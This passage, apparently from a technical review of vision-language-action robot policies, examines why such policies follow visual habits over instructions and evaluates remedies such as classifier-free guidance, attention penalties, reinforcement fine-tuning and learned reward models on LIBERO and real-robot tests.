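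A simpler approach is to make the policy attend less to the image. Gerigk and colleagues tried this by adding the average attention from action tokens to image tokens to the training loss. It worked fairly well for SmolVLA, which reached 67% success on crossed LIBERO trials, compared with 73% for scrubbing. But π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of trials and succeeded in only 3%, while π0.5 took it in 79% and never succeeded.

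The likely reason is that visual information has other ways to reach the action. Text and image features can mix inside a vision-language model before the action expert uses them, so attention to a text token may also carry information from the image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* cites a study that found the target's location in text tokens as well as image tokens. Information also moves from text tokens to image tokens. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) examined π0.5 on LIBERO and found that text tokens received a lot of attention but had little effect on the predicted action, apparently because image tokens had absorbed most of the linguistic information.

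A high language share also doesn't rule out the shortcut. In this experiment, it rose above 90% in every model trained with the attention penalty, including the two that kept the shortcut. Language share is measured only on the first frame of each episode, so the policy may start following the cue later.

### Beyond two tasks

Every scrubbing test uses only two tasks, and the policy was trained on both instructions, so a single word is enough to tell the instructions apart. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) describes policies in which a familiar noun triggers the action it accompanied in training, even after the verb changes. Scrubbing the image would not prevent this, and the two-task tests would not reveal it.

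Larger datasets pose another problem. The two tasks in each test share the same objects, so their images differ mainly in the irrelevant cue. In a mixed dataset, the objects also help identify the task. A can of soup makes "pick up the soup" more likely, and scrubbing the features until the classifier can't identify the task might also remove information the robot needs to find the can. Gerigk and colleagues have not tested scrubbing with many tasks. The classifier also needs task labels, so someone would have to decide which of thousands of freely worded instructions describe the same task.

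The strength of the extra loss, w, also needs tuning. On LIBERO, the chosen w ranged from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for MiniVLA, another small VLA. For SmolVLA with the older backbone, it was 1 on LIBERO and 0.175 on RoboTwin. Gerigk and colleagues chose these values partly by the policies' success on crossed trials, so the simulated results are probably somewhat optimistic. The real-robot experiments avoid this problem because they reused the LIBERO values. But someone with an ordinary dataset may not know which cue the policy has learned, and then couldn't build crossed trials. Gerigk and colleagues leave open how to choose w from the matched data alone.

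## Can guidance at inference make the instruction count for more?

Guidance changes how a trained policy chooses its actions, whereas task scrubbing and staged training change what the policy learns. The policy predicts each action twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this technique, called classifier-free guidance, in 2022 for image generators, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely.

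### From Bayes' rule to the guidance formula

Like BayesVLA, guidance starts from Bayes' rule, which splits a policy into a vision-only prior and a likelihood for the instruction. If o is what the robot observes, then

p(a|o,ℓ) ∝ p(a|o) p(ℓ|a,o).

BayesVLA trains the two factors one after the other. Guidance instead raises the likelihood to a power w, the guidance scale:

p_w(a|o,ℓ) ∝ p(a|o) p(ℓ|a,o)^w.

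When the guidance weight w is 0, the robot ignores the instruction, and when w is 1, it acts like the ordinary policy. Above 1, the instruction influences the robot's actions more than it did in training.

Suppose most of the kitchen demonstrations show the robot picking up a bowl, and a user asks for the mug. The priors are 0.9 for the bowl and 0.1 for the mug, and the likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.75.

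| w | Weight of the bowl | Weight of the mug | Chance of the bowl | Chance of the mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.25² = 0.056 | 0.1 × 0.75² = 0.056 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.25³ = 0.014 | 0.1 × 0.75³ = 0.042 | 25% | 75% |

The instruction fits the mug three times as well as the bowl, but the prior odds are nine to one for the bowl, so the ordinary policy (w = 1) picks the wrong object 75% of the time. Each increase of 1 in w triples the odds of the mug, and at w = 3 the robot picks it 75% of the time.

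If the instruction fitted both objects equally well, the robot would pick the bowl 90% of the time whatever the value of w. With likelihoods of 0.49 for the bowl and 0.51 for the other object, w would have to be about 55 to make the two equally likely. Such a large scale would also magnify every small error in the predictions.

A policy does not output p(ℓ|a,o), but Bayes' rule makes it proportional to p(a|o,ℓ) / p(a|o) for a given scene and instruction. Substituting this ratio and taking logarithms gives

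log p_w(a|o,ℓ) = log p(a|o) + w [log p(a|o,ℓ) − log p(a|o)] + constant.

A policy that outputs discrete action tokens can apply this formula to its token scores. In flow matching, the velocity depends linearly on the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy action chunk, so the same rule applies to velocities:

u_w = u₀ + w(u₁ − u₀).

Here u₁ is the velocity with the instruction and u₀ the velocity without it, both computed from the same noisy chunk. The robot follows u_w at every step. This only approximates p_w, because reweighting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then reweighting.

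### Mixing finished actions

Another option is to finish both predictions and then mix the two action chunks. This works with almost any policy, but it no longer reweights a distribution, and the result can be an action that neither prediction supports.

If the bowl is 10 cm to the left of the gripper (−10) and the mug is 10 cm to the right (+10), a policy that outputs the average of the possible targets aims at 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8 without the instruction and at 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10 = −5 with it. Mixing these at w = 3 gives −8 + 3 × 3 = 1, nearly halfway between the two objects. Guiding the distribution at the same scale would send the gripper to the mug 75% of the time and never to the space in between.

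A policy that samples one target at a time can instead overshoot the target or get no benefit from guidance. Suppose the chunk without the instruction goes to the bowl at −10 cm and the chunk with it goes to the mug at 10 cm. Mixing them at w = 1.5 gives −10 + 1.5 × 20 = 20, which is 10 cm past the mug. If both chunks go to the bowl, mixing changes nothing. Real chunks cover only a short movement, though, so the robot has a chance to correct its course with the next one.

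*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) compares several ways of producing actions and does not use guidance for one of them because guidance "reweights a distribution". In its version of guidance, the second prediction omits both the images and the instruction, so guidance amplifies the effect of both. To counter the vision shortcut, the second prediction has to keep the images and omit only the instruction.

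### Instruction dropout

Most policies are trained only with instructions, so their predictions for a blank instruction may be poor. The usual remedy is instruction dropout, which replaces the instruction with a blank or a null token in a small random share of the training examples. One network then learns to predict actions both with and without an instruction.

An early robotic example, *GATS* (Żołna, Cabi and colleagues, 2024), joined frozen language and vision models into a single agent. It masked the text with a probability of 0.02 in training and used guidance equivalent to w = 1.5. On Language-Table, a simulated task of pushing eight blocks around, guidance raised success from 83.2% to 89.0% for an agent with an image model. With two versions of a video model, success rose from 73.6% to 76.8% and from 75.0% to 75.6%. Each score comes from 500 episodes, so the first gain is probably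 real, but the other two could be chance. The same blocks allow many tasks, so these agents needed their instructions even without guidance.

*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a VLA from the company Tommoro Robotics that learns general movements from play data without language and then trains on tasks with some instructions masked. Large values of w made its motion too aggressive. To limit this, the robot keeps the direction of the guided velocity but rescales it to the length of the ordinary one. The best value of w varied between tasks, and turning guidance off was sometimes best. The developers think current robot datasets are too small to teach a strong instruction-free policy. Their main tests had the robot repeat one task for an hour, so the results are little evidence of whether guidance helps it switch between tasks.

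Guidance can raise a policy's success rate for reasons other than closer attention to the instruction. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GR00T N1 with 10% instruction dropout and compared several kinds of guidance on two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks. Amplifying the instruction raised average success from 38.8% to 42.5%. The paper's own method, which steers away from a damaged version of the policy where the actions within a chunk cannot influence one another, reached 53.6%, mainly by making the movements smoother. Both the normal and damaged versions receive the instruction, so amplifying it cannot explain this gain. Even amplifying the instruction raised success at picking up strawberries from 43.6% to 50.0%, though the robot had been trained only on that task and had no other task to choose.

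### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues designed Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) for existing policies, and tested it on instructions that conflict with the usual task. It has three steps:

1. Predict an action chunk a₁ from the image and the instruction.
2. Predict a second chunk a₀ from the image alone. The training-free version uses the same policy with a blank instruction. The stronger version uses a separate model trained without instructions.
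3. Execute a₀ + w(a₁ − a₀).

The table shows averages on LIBERO-CF, which tests policies on a different task in a familiar scene. The three figures in each cell are for no guidance, training-free guidance and guidance with the separate vision-only model.

| Policy | Instructed task: grounding | Instructed task: success | Trained task: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 40.5% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 16.8% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 43.5% → 36.2% |
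| π0 | 28.8% → 31.9% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 27.6% → 25.8% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% → 39.7% → 41.0% | 13.8% → 19.5% → 17.1% | 39.3% → 42.6% → 31.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 5.8% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 0.9% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 76.3% → 41.0% |

With guidance from the vision-only model, π0.5 completes the instructed task 8.5 points more often and the trained task 24.7 points less often, so many of the trials that guidance diverts from the trained task end in failure. For π0, almost all of these trials fail. Guidance lowers success at the trained task in every case except X-VLA with the training-free version, but all four policies still complete the trained task more often than the instructed one.

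In the CF-Spatial scenes, guidance with the vision-only model raised π0.5's success from 24.4% to 31.6%. That is about a quarter of the gain from removing the trained object, which raised success to 54.4%. The gap suggests how much of the policy's skill guidance leaves unused, though removal would also help a policy that ignores the instruction.

OpenVLA-OFT may gain so little partly because it is trained to minimise absolute error, which makes the median of the possible targets its best single prediction. In the kitchen example, the bowl has a 90% chance of being the target without the instruction and a 75% chance with it, so the median is the bowl's position in both cases. The two predictions are then identical, and mixing them has no effect.

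### When dropout makes guidance worse

Fang and colleagues also tried the standard method, fine-tuning π0.5 with instruction dropout and using that one network for both predictions. The resulting policy did much worse than π0.5 without guidance.

| Version of π0.5 | CF-Spatial: instructed task | CF-Spatial: trained task | CF-Long: instructed task | CF-Long: trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 24.4% | 56.9% | 15.8% | 50.4% |
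| Guidance after dropout training | 3.7% | 86.5% | 2.7% | 71.3% |
| Training-free guidance | 27.3% | 33.3% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Guidance with a vision-only model | 31.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that dropout weakens the policy's use of language. This fits the information argument. In most LIBERO scenes the image identifies the task, so a policy can fit the examples with blanked instructions perfectly by doing whatever is usual in the scene. Those examples train the vision shortcut, and the policy uses the same weights when it is given an instruction. In Language-Table the image does not identify the task, so blanked examples cannot teach this shortcut. They did not report results for the dropout-trained policy without guidance, so the guidance itself could have caused part of the harm.

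A separate vision-only model avoids this problem because training it doesn't change the original policy. Its predictions are also more reliable than those from giving the original policy a blank instruction, which can be poor if the policy was never trained with one.

### Guidance on a real robot

In the real-robot trials, where π0.5 had one well-practised task per scene, guidance with a vision-only model raised average grounding by 9.4 points and success by 17.2. When asked for the Pringles, the robot reached for the can in all ten trials and picked it up in four, compared with eight and two without guidance. Guidance mostly failed to correct the old behaviour with the three identical cups. When asked for the left cup, the robot still reached for the middle one in seven of ten trials.

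Fang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations of four alternative tasks: picking up the left cup, picking up the right cup, putting a cup on a plate, and putting a cup in a basket.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, all the successes came from the plate task, which the unguided policy already completed in three of ten trials. The policy never succeeded at the other three tasks, with or without guidance. One demonstration with guidance worked about as well as two without it. Guidance therefore saves some data, but only when the policy has already partly learned the behaviour.

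Guidance adds a moderate amount of computation. Predicting a chunk of 15 actions took 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 with the training-free version and 133 with the separate model. The separate model also nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes, and took about three hours to train on LIBERO with eight H100 processors.

### DeLock

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of one task can leave a policy unable to do anything else. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) call this lock-in and distinguish between concept lock-in, where the robot keeps choosing the trained object, and spatial lock-in, where it keeps going to the trained place. Their method, DeLock, has one part for training and one for inference.

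The training part protects the visual encoder, the network that turns images into features. Standard fine-tuning code for π0.5 can limit changes to the language model and action expert while leaving this encoder free to change. DeLock adds a penalty for moving its weights θ away from their pretrained values θ_pre:

L = L_action + λ‖θ − θ_pre‖².

At inference, DeLock compares the new instruction with the trained one instead of with a blank. If u₊ is the velocity for the new instruction and u₋ the velocity for the trained one, the robot follows

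u₋ + w(u₊ − u₋)

at every flow-matching step. The policy knows the trained instruction well, so u₋ represents the habit that guidance has to overcome, without the confusion a blank might cause.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 separately on each task, with 100 demonstrations in simulation or 80 on a real robot, and then tested it with a changed instruction. In three tasks, the new instruction changed the object or swapped the roles of two objects. In three others, it changed the position, and in the last, it specified a cabinet door with a different label in a different position. They ran 20 trials per task.

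| Version | New objects or roles | New positions | New label and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty only | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Frozen encoder and guidance | 43 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 4 of 20 |
| Penalty and guidance | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 13 of 20 |

The penalty alone nearly solves the object tasks. The demonstrations for these tasks placed the objects all over the table, so the robot had practised reaching everywhere and only needed to recognise a different target. Guidance adds five successes, which could be chance.

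The position tasks are different because the demonstrations always went to the same place. Neither the penalty nor guidance ever succeeded on them alone, but together they succeeded in 11, 13 and 14 of 20 trials. Evidently the encoder has to keep the two places distinct, and guidance has to strengthen that distinction enough to overcome the trained movement.

With only two plates, guidance might succeed just by pushing the robot away from the one used in training, whatever the new instruction meant. Huang and colleagues tested this with the nonsensical instruction "put mug on write plate". The robot went to the left plate, as in training, so changing the wording alone did not redirect it. They don't report the number of trials, and a third plate would make a stronger test.

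A larger fine-tuning dataset did not solve the position problem either. π0.5-DROID, a version trained on the much larger DROID dataset, succeeded in 8 of 20 trials when asked for the right cup and 11 of 20 when asked for the left, about what a random choice would give. DeLock succeeded in 20 trials for the right cup and 14 for the left.

DeLock requires someone to specify which trained instruction to steer away from. That is easy after fine-tuning on one task, but a policy trained on hundreds of tasks may default to a different one in every scene. If the user gives the trained instruction itself, the two velocities are equal and the robot acts as usual.

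### Residual Semantic Steering

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines guidance against a blank instruction with training on paraphrases. The paper describes the guidance as a way to suppress visual bias, but its formula is the same as classifier-free guidance.

They tested it on LIBERO with damaged instructions, including shuffled words, masked words, blanks and the phrase "do something". Guidance alone raised π0.5's average success from 75.9% to 84.4%. Much of the gain came from instructions that contain no information about the task. With a blank instruction, success rose from 50.1% to 70.5%, and the results for each suite closely match those of the vision-only model that Lian and colleagues trained.

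| LIBERO suite | π0.5, blank instruction | π0.5 with guidance, blank instruction | Lian and colleagues' vision-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 65.0% | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| Object | 51.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Long | 72.0% | 84.8% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

If the blank instruction and the null input are the same, the two predictions in the guidance formula are identical, so the formula cannot produce this improvement. A difference in training is the more likely cause. Zhan and colleagues plot separate training curves for the guided versions, whose training may have included examples without instructions.

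Zhan and colleagues' test of different scales supports this explanation. At a scale of 1.05, which amplifies the words' effect by only 5%, π0.5 averaged 84.3%, compared with 84.8% at the best scale, so nearly all of the gain was present with very little guidance. When told to "do something", the robot completed the scene's original task in 69.1% of trials, up from 46.9%, even though they suggest that their method may make it hesitate when an instruction is vague.

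Guidance helped much less on tasks where the instruction determines the goal. On reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, it raised π0's success from 45.1% to 49.3%, while paraphrase training raised it to 66.8%. For π0.5, guidance added less than one point. In another test, π0.5 was trained without two LIBERO-Goal tasks and then briefly adapted to them. Average success was 49.7% without guidance, 48.0% with it and 55.7% with paraphrase training. The method makes policies more tolerant of damaged sentences, but these results give little reason to think its guidance improves goal binding.

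### Choosing the scale

When the guidance scale w is too low, the policy still acts out of habit, and when it is too high, the policy's movements get worse. Fang and colleagues saw both effects and settled on 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. They seem to have chosen these values on the same benchmark they report, so the simulated gains may be slightly overstated. In Zhan and colleagues' tests with the original instructions, π0's success rate fell from 92.5% at a scale of 1.25 to 82.0% at 3.0, while π0.5's fell by only about one point.

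One fixed scale also treats every moment of an episode alike, though the instruction matters most when the robot is choosing a target and least when it is closing its gripper. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) instead varies the guidance weight, for policies that write out their reasoning before acting. At each flow-matching step, small learned networks called critics estimate how useful it is to follow the reasoning and set the weight accordingly. The weight can fall below 1 when the reasoning looks wrong. A similar controller could adjust the weight of a user's instruction, but it would need training data in which following the instruction and following the policy's habit lead to different outcomes. Otherwise, the critics could learn the same shortcut as the policy.

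### What guidance reveals about the policy

Guidance adds no information about the instruction. In CAG, the vision-only model never receives the words, so all information about them comes from the original policy. DeLock goes from no successes to 14 in 20 without any change in the weights, so the policy must already have computed different velocities for "left" and "right", even though its unguided actions led to the same cup. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result inside policies, where intermediate action predictions respond to a changed instruction but the instruction contributes only weakly to the final action.

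A failure is harder to interpret because the policy may lack the skill, the two predictions may be the same, or the difference between them may point in the wrong direction. DeLock's comparison of fine-tuning with and without the penalty helps separate these cases. After ordinary fine-tuning, guidance failed in all 60 trials with new positions, but after fine-tuning with the penalty it succeeded in 38. Ordinary fine-tuning had damaged something in the pretrained policy that guidance could use.

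Guidance would strengthen a memorised link between a sentence and a movement just as readily as a real connection between the words and the scene. Moving the instructed object before comparing the two predictions would show which one the policy has learned. If the difference between the predictions follows the object to its new position, the connection is real. If it still points to the old position, a larger w will only make the policy repeat the mistake more consistently.

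## Does rewarding the instructed outcome teach compliance?

Guidance can only amplify the effect an instruction already has on a policy. Reinforcement learning can go further because it scores what the robot achieves. But most studies have trained on scenes where the requested task is also the usual one, so the policy loses no reward by ignoring the instruction.

### From outcome to advantage

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a VLA that has learned from demonstrations attempts tasks, usually in a simulator. The reward R(τ,ℓ) is 1 if the trajectory τ meets the goal in the instruction ℓ, and 0 otherwise. One widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each state. It then makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than the critic predicted.

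GRPO needs no critic, because an attempt's advantage is how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Here are four groups of eight attempts:

| Situation | Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual task, mastered | 8 of 8 | 0 | – |
| Usual task, object sometimes dropped | 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Unusual task, robot always does the usual one | 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
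| Unusual task, one lucky attempt | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If each scene has only one task, a policy that ignores the instruction and relies on vision can earn full reward, and training then won't correct it. While the policy still drops objects, the updates favour firmer grasps, whether or not it used the instruction to choose the object.

In the third row, no attempt is better than the others, so comparing them gives no training signal. PPO gets stuck there too, because its critic learns to predict zero. In Learning from Hindsight, Xu and colleagues provide a signal by relabelling failures. Chance successes can also provide one, but slowly. If 1% of attempts reach the instructed goal, only about 8% of groups contain a success, compared with 57% if 10% of attempts do.

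Rewarding the instructed outcome teaches compliance when one scene has several tasks and the policy sometimes succeeds at each. Suppose a policy ignores the instruction and picks the bowl or the mug equally often. In eight attempts where the instruction names the bowl, the four that pick the bowl have an advantage of +1 and the four that pick the mug have −1. The signs reverse when the instruction names the mug. Averaged over both instructions, picking the bowl has an advantage of zero, so the policy can exceed 50% success only by using the instruction to choose the object.

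### Success rewards on LIBERO

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO's demonstrations, then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds, rewarding success on the same tasks. Success during training rose from about 80% to 88%. They tested the policy on LIBERO-PRO before and after PPO, with 500 episodes per score.

| LIBERO suite | Familiar tasks | Objects swapped | Different task requested |
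|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.0% → 96.0% | 55.4% → 55.4% | 21.2% → 20.2% |
| Object | 97.8% → 98.0% | 23.8% → 22.4% | 16.6% → 16.8% |
| Goal | 93.6% → 93.0% | 40.2% → 40.4% | 19.4% → 16.4% |
| Long | 94.4% → 91.8% | 15.2% → 16.0% | 15.0% → 18.8% |

Average success on the different tasks was 18% before and after. For three of the suites, this is expected from the first two GRPO cases, since each scene had essentially one task. In the Goal suite, the reward depended on the instruction, but the policy already completed most of the tasks and could do so by retrieving memorised movements.

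Chen and colleagues gave the same PPO training to policies that had first learned from scenes where one instruction requires different movements. Those policies mostly kept their lead over the ordinary policy. On Goal, the two versions completed 31.4% and 38.0% of the different tasks after PPO, while the ordinary policy completed 16.4%. At least in one short run per policy, reinforcement learning neither created the ability to follow instructions nor removed it.

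### New objects, new words and better hands

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares OpenVLA trained by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations with OpenVLA trained by PPO, on a simulated task of putting an object on a plate. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. Training used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, but each scene held only one object and one yellow plate, so the policy never needed the instruction to tell which object to move or where to put it.

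The table gives averages over three seeds. A receptacle is whatever the object goes on or into.

| Test | Grasp accuracy: imitation → PPO | Success: imitation → PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 92.2% → 97.4% | 78.1% → 93.8% |
| New wording | 88.5% → 96.9% | 67.2% → 89.1% |
| One new object | 81.8% → 87.5% | 45.3% → 71.4% |
| Two familiar objects | 79.7% → 82.3% | 61.5% → 75.0% |
| Two new objects | 65.6% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 57.8% |
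| One new receptacle | 84.4% → 91.1% | 61.5% → 75.0% |
| Two new receptacles | 86.5% → 88.5% | 45.8% → 59.9% |
| New starting pose for the robot | 64.6% → 91.7% | 33.9% → 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 57.3% → 89.1% | 28.6% → 74.5% |

The largest gains, about 46 points each, are in the last two rows, which test execution. Liu and colleagues also interpret the gains on new wording and new objects as better semantic grounding. But with only one object on the table, a policy could do well on new wording by relying less on the words. They themselves suggest that trial and error taught the policy a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object, which is a motor skill.

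The informative rows are those with two objects or two receptacles, where the robot has to choose. Adding a second familiar object lowered success by 16.6 points for imitation and 18.8 for PPO. Adding a second new object lowered it by 15.6 and 13.6 points, and adding a second new receptacle by 15.7 and 15.1. The PPO policy did better in every row, but having to choose lowered its success about as much as it lowered imitation's. With two familiar objects, PPO's grasp accuracy was only 2.6 points higher, about the size of the variation between seeds.

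Both policies grasped the correct one of two familiar objects about 80% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenVLA evidently used the object's name to some extent, though neither kind of fine-tuning required it to.

### Two kinds of preference pair

Preference training compares trajectories instead of scoring them. Trajectory-wise Preference Optimization (TPO) adapts a method for training language models, Direct Preference Optimization, to robots. It takes a preferred trajectory τ⁺ and a rejected one τ⁻, recorded under the same instruction. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, give the loss as

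L = −log sigmoid( β [q(τ⁺) − q(τ⁻)] ),

averaged over pairs. Here q(τ) is the average, over the steps of the trajectory, of log π′(a|s) − log π(a|s), where π′ is the policy in training, π is the original policy and s is the state. It measures how much more likely training has made the trajectory, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start q is zero for both trajectories, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as τ⁺ becomes more likely relative to τ⁻.

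What the policy learns depends on the pair of trajectories. Suppose the instruction names the mug, and the robot places it in one trajectory and drops it in the other. The policy can push the loss towards zero by learning to hold the mug properly, without ever using the instruction.

Now suppose the robot competently places the mug in one trajectory and the bowl in the other. The pair appears twice in training, once with each instruction and with the preference reversed. Let d be β times the difference in q between the two trajectories. If neither the original policy nor the new one uses the instruction, d is the same both times, and the average loss is

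½ [−log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d)] ≥ log 2.

The minimum is at d = 0, which is where training started. The policy can lower this loss only by using the instruction. Both orders are necessary because if the mug is always the preferred choice in that scene, the policy can learn a new bias toward the mug.

STARE-VLA learns by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same instruction. Its innovation is to divide trajectories into stages, such as reach, grasp, transport and place, and to compare two attempts at a stage only if both completed the previous one. Each stage also has a penalty. For reaching, it is the average distance from the gripper to the target object, so an attempt that goes to the wrong object would be penalized more. Training then continues with PPO, using similar step-by-step rewards. Xu and colleagues report success rates of 98.0% on SimplerEnv and 96.4% on ManiSkill3,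 another simulated benchmark. The method does not need scenes with several tasks, and SimplerEnv's commonly used tasks each have their own objects, so high success there is good evidence of skill but weak evidence that the policy follows its instructions.

Liu and colleagues also tried TPO, using their sparse reward to choose the preferred trajectories, and it did worse than PPO. They suggest this was because such a reward separates good and bad trajectories poorly, and because the recorded attempts differ too much from what the policy does once training changes it.

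*VISTA* (2026) uses a visual version of the compliance pair. It draws a track on the camera image and labels the action chunk that follows the track as preferred over another chunk from the same batch. Both chunks come from the instruction-following dataset, so the preference depends on which one fits the track. Replacing the track with an instruction and taking both chunks from the same scene would give the language version.

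### When the reward never reads the instruction

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, replace the simulator with a learned one, a 138-million-parameter network that predicts the next camera images from the current image and the robot's actions. The policy proposes several action chunks, the network predicts what each would look like, and GRPO favours those whose predicted images are closest to the recorded demonstration. The reward is

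R = −Σ [λ₁ × pixel error + λ₂ × perceptual difference],

summed over the predicted frames, with λ₁ and λ₂ as weights.

This avoids groups in which every attempt earns zero reward, because some predictions are always closer to the recording than others. About 400 training steps were enough to beat a supervised baseline trained for 150,000. But the reward doesn't include the instruction, and the learned simulator doesn't receive it either. The policy is still rewarded for reproducing the demonstration, as in imitation learning, and a request that nobody demonstrated would have no recording to compare with. Li and colleagues used LIBERO, where only the Goal suite pairs one scene with several demonstrated tasks.

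### Training the words instead of the policy

In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) freeze the policy and train a vision-language model to rewrite the user's instruction. For example, the policy does better on "put champagne glass on plate" when the command refers to "the tall white glass". For each image and instruction, the model generates a group of commands, the policy executes each one, and GRPO reinforces the wordings that led to success.

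The zero-advantage problem also arises when the proposed commands are near-synonyms, because the robot behaves the same way under all of them and the rewards don't distinguish between them. Shodiev and colleagues therefore prompt the model to vary details that could change the robot's behaviour, such as colour, shape and position.

Their main benchmark, VL-Think, does allow several tasks per scene. The robot places the same object each time, and the instruction determines which board it should go on, such as the one with a certain arrow or weather icon. With rewriting, average success rose from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA. Two general methods for optimising prompts were also tested with OpenVLA, where TextGrad reached 38.6% and GEPA reached 55.2%.

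Success in these tasks depends on choosing the right board, so the gains are partly gains in compliance. The rewriter can use the image to work out which board the user means and give the policy a plainer description. This helps, but it doesn't teach the policy itself to comply, and rewording wouldn't help a policy that ignored its instruction completely.

### A reward for matching the instruction

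STARE-VLA, VLA-RFT and VLA Grounder report success rates, as does most work on reinforcement learning for VLAs. Fang and colleagues' grounding rate would help separate gains in compliance from gains in skill.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) rewards compliance more directly. It trains a network on combinations of image, instruction and action. Recorded combinations are positive examples, and replacing either the instruction or the action makes a negative one. The replacements are neither too similar nor too different, to avoid the false negatives that affect contrastive losses. Replacing both might produce a valid combination, so the method treats the result as unlabelled.

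A second network distinguishes the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. If D_match and D_expert are the two networks' outputs, the reward is

r = (1 − w) log D_expert + w log D_match.

The policy then trains only on the existing demonstrations, imitating them again with more weight on action chunks that the learned critic values above the average for their situation. It never practises a mismatched instruction, so the reward can affect it only by changing the weight of each demonstrated chunk. Chunks where the robot commits to a target may gain weight, but the benchmark scores do not establish this.

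| LIBERO suite | Objects moved: π0.5 → CounterAlign | Different task: π0.5 → CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 53% → 60% | 55% → 63% |
| Object | 19% → 51% | 10% → 26% |
| Goal | 29% → 41% | 17% → 46% |
| Long | 6% → 11% | 17% → 29% |

Average success on different tasks rose from 25% to 41% without training on those tasks. The largest gain was on Goal, where the tasks share a scene, so mismatched instructions are still feasible. This is as one would expect if the reward teaches which action goes with which instruction. However, success with altered objects fell from 90% to 82% on Goal and from 89% to 80% on Object.

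In *APT*, Xu and colleagues found that π0.5 almost never completed the different tasks. But after correcting how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policy, Chen and colleagues got 53.0%, 11.0%, 21.2% and 17.0% for the official π0.5, close to Kondoh and colleagues' baseline figures. If a delivery fault caused the near-zero scores, LangForce's apparent lead over π0.5 on those tasks disappears.

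### Do reward models read the instruction?

Outside a simulator, there is no automatic check of whether the robot achieved the goal, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to score videos of the robot. These scores can teach compliance only if they change correctly when the instruction changes.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested this with swapped instructions in *TOPReward*. The method prompts an ordinary vision-language model to judge whether a video shows the task being completed, and uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. On 150 successful episodes, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with one from another task. They also scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and rescaled the resulting grid of scores so that each row and column summed to one. Correct pairs averaged 0.420 with TOPReward and 0.149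 with Robometer, a model trained specifically to score robots. The average expected by chance is 0.05.

An instruction taken from another task is often easy to reject because it doesn't match the scene. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the robot had opened either the middle or the upper drawer of the same cabinet. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than attempts that opened the upper one. Its scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer.

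Training on such a reward can reinforce the wrong outcome almost as strongly as the instructed one. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion policies, which are smaller than VLAs and specific to one task, to open the middle drawer. At the start, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer. The overall average was 0.32 because most failures achieved little, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. In a GRPO group with one success, one wrong drawer and six other failures, these scores would give advantages of +1.81 for the success, +1.65 for the wrong drawer and −0.58 for each of the other failures.

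Luo and colleagues used PPO and found the same pattern.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

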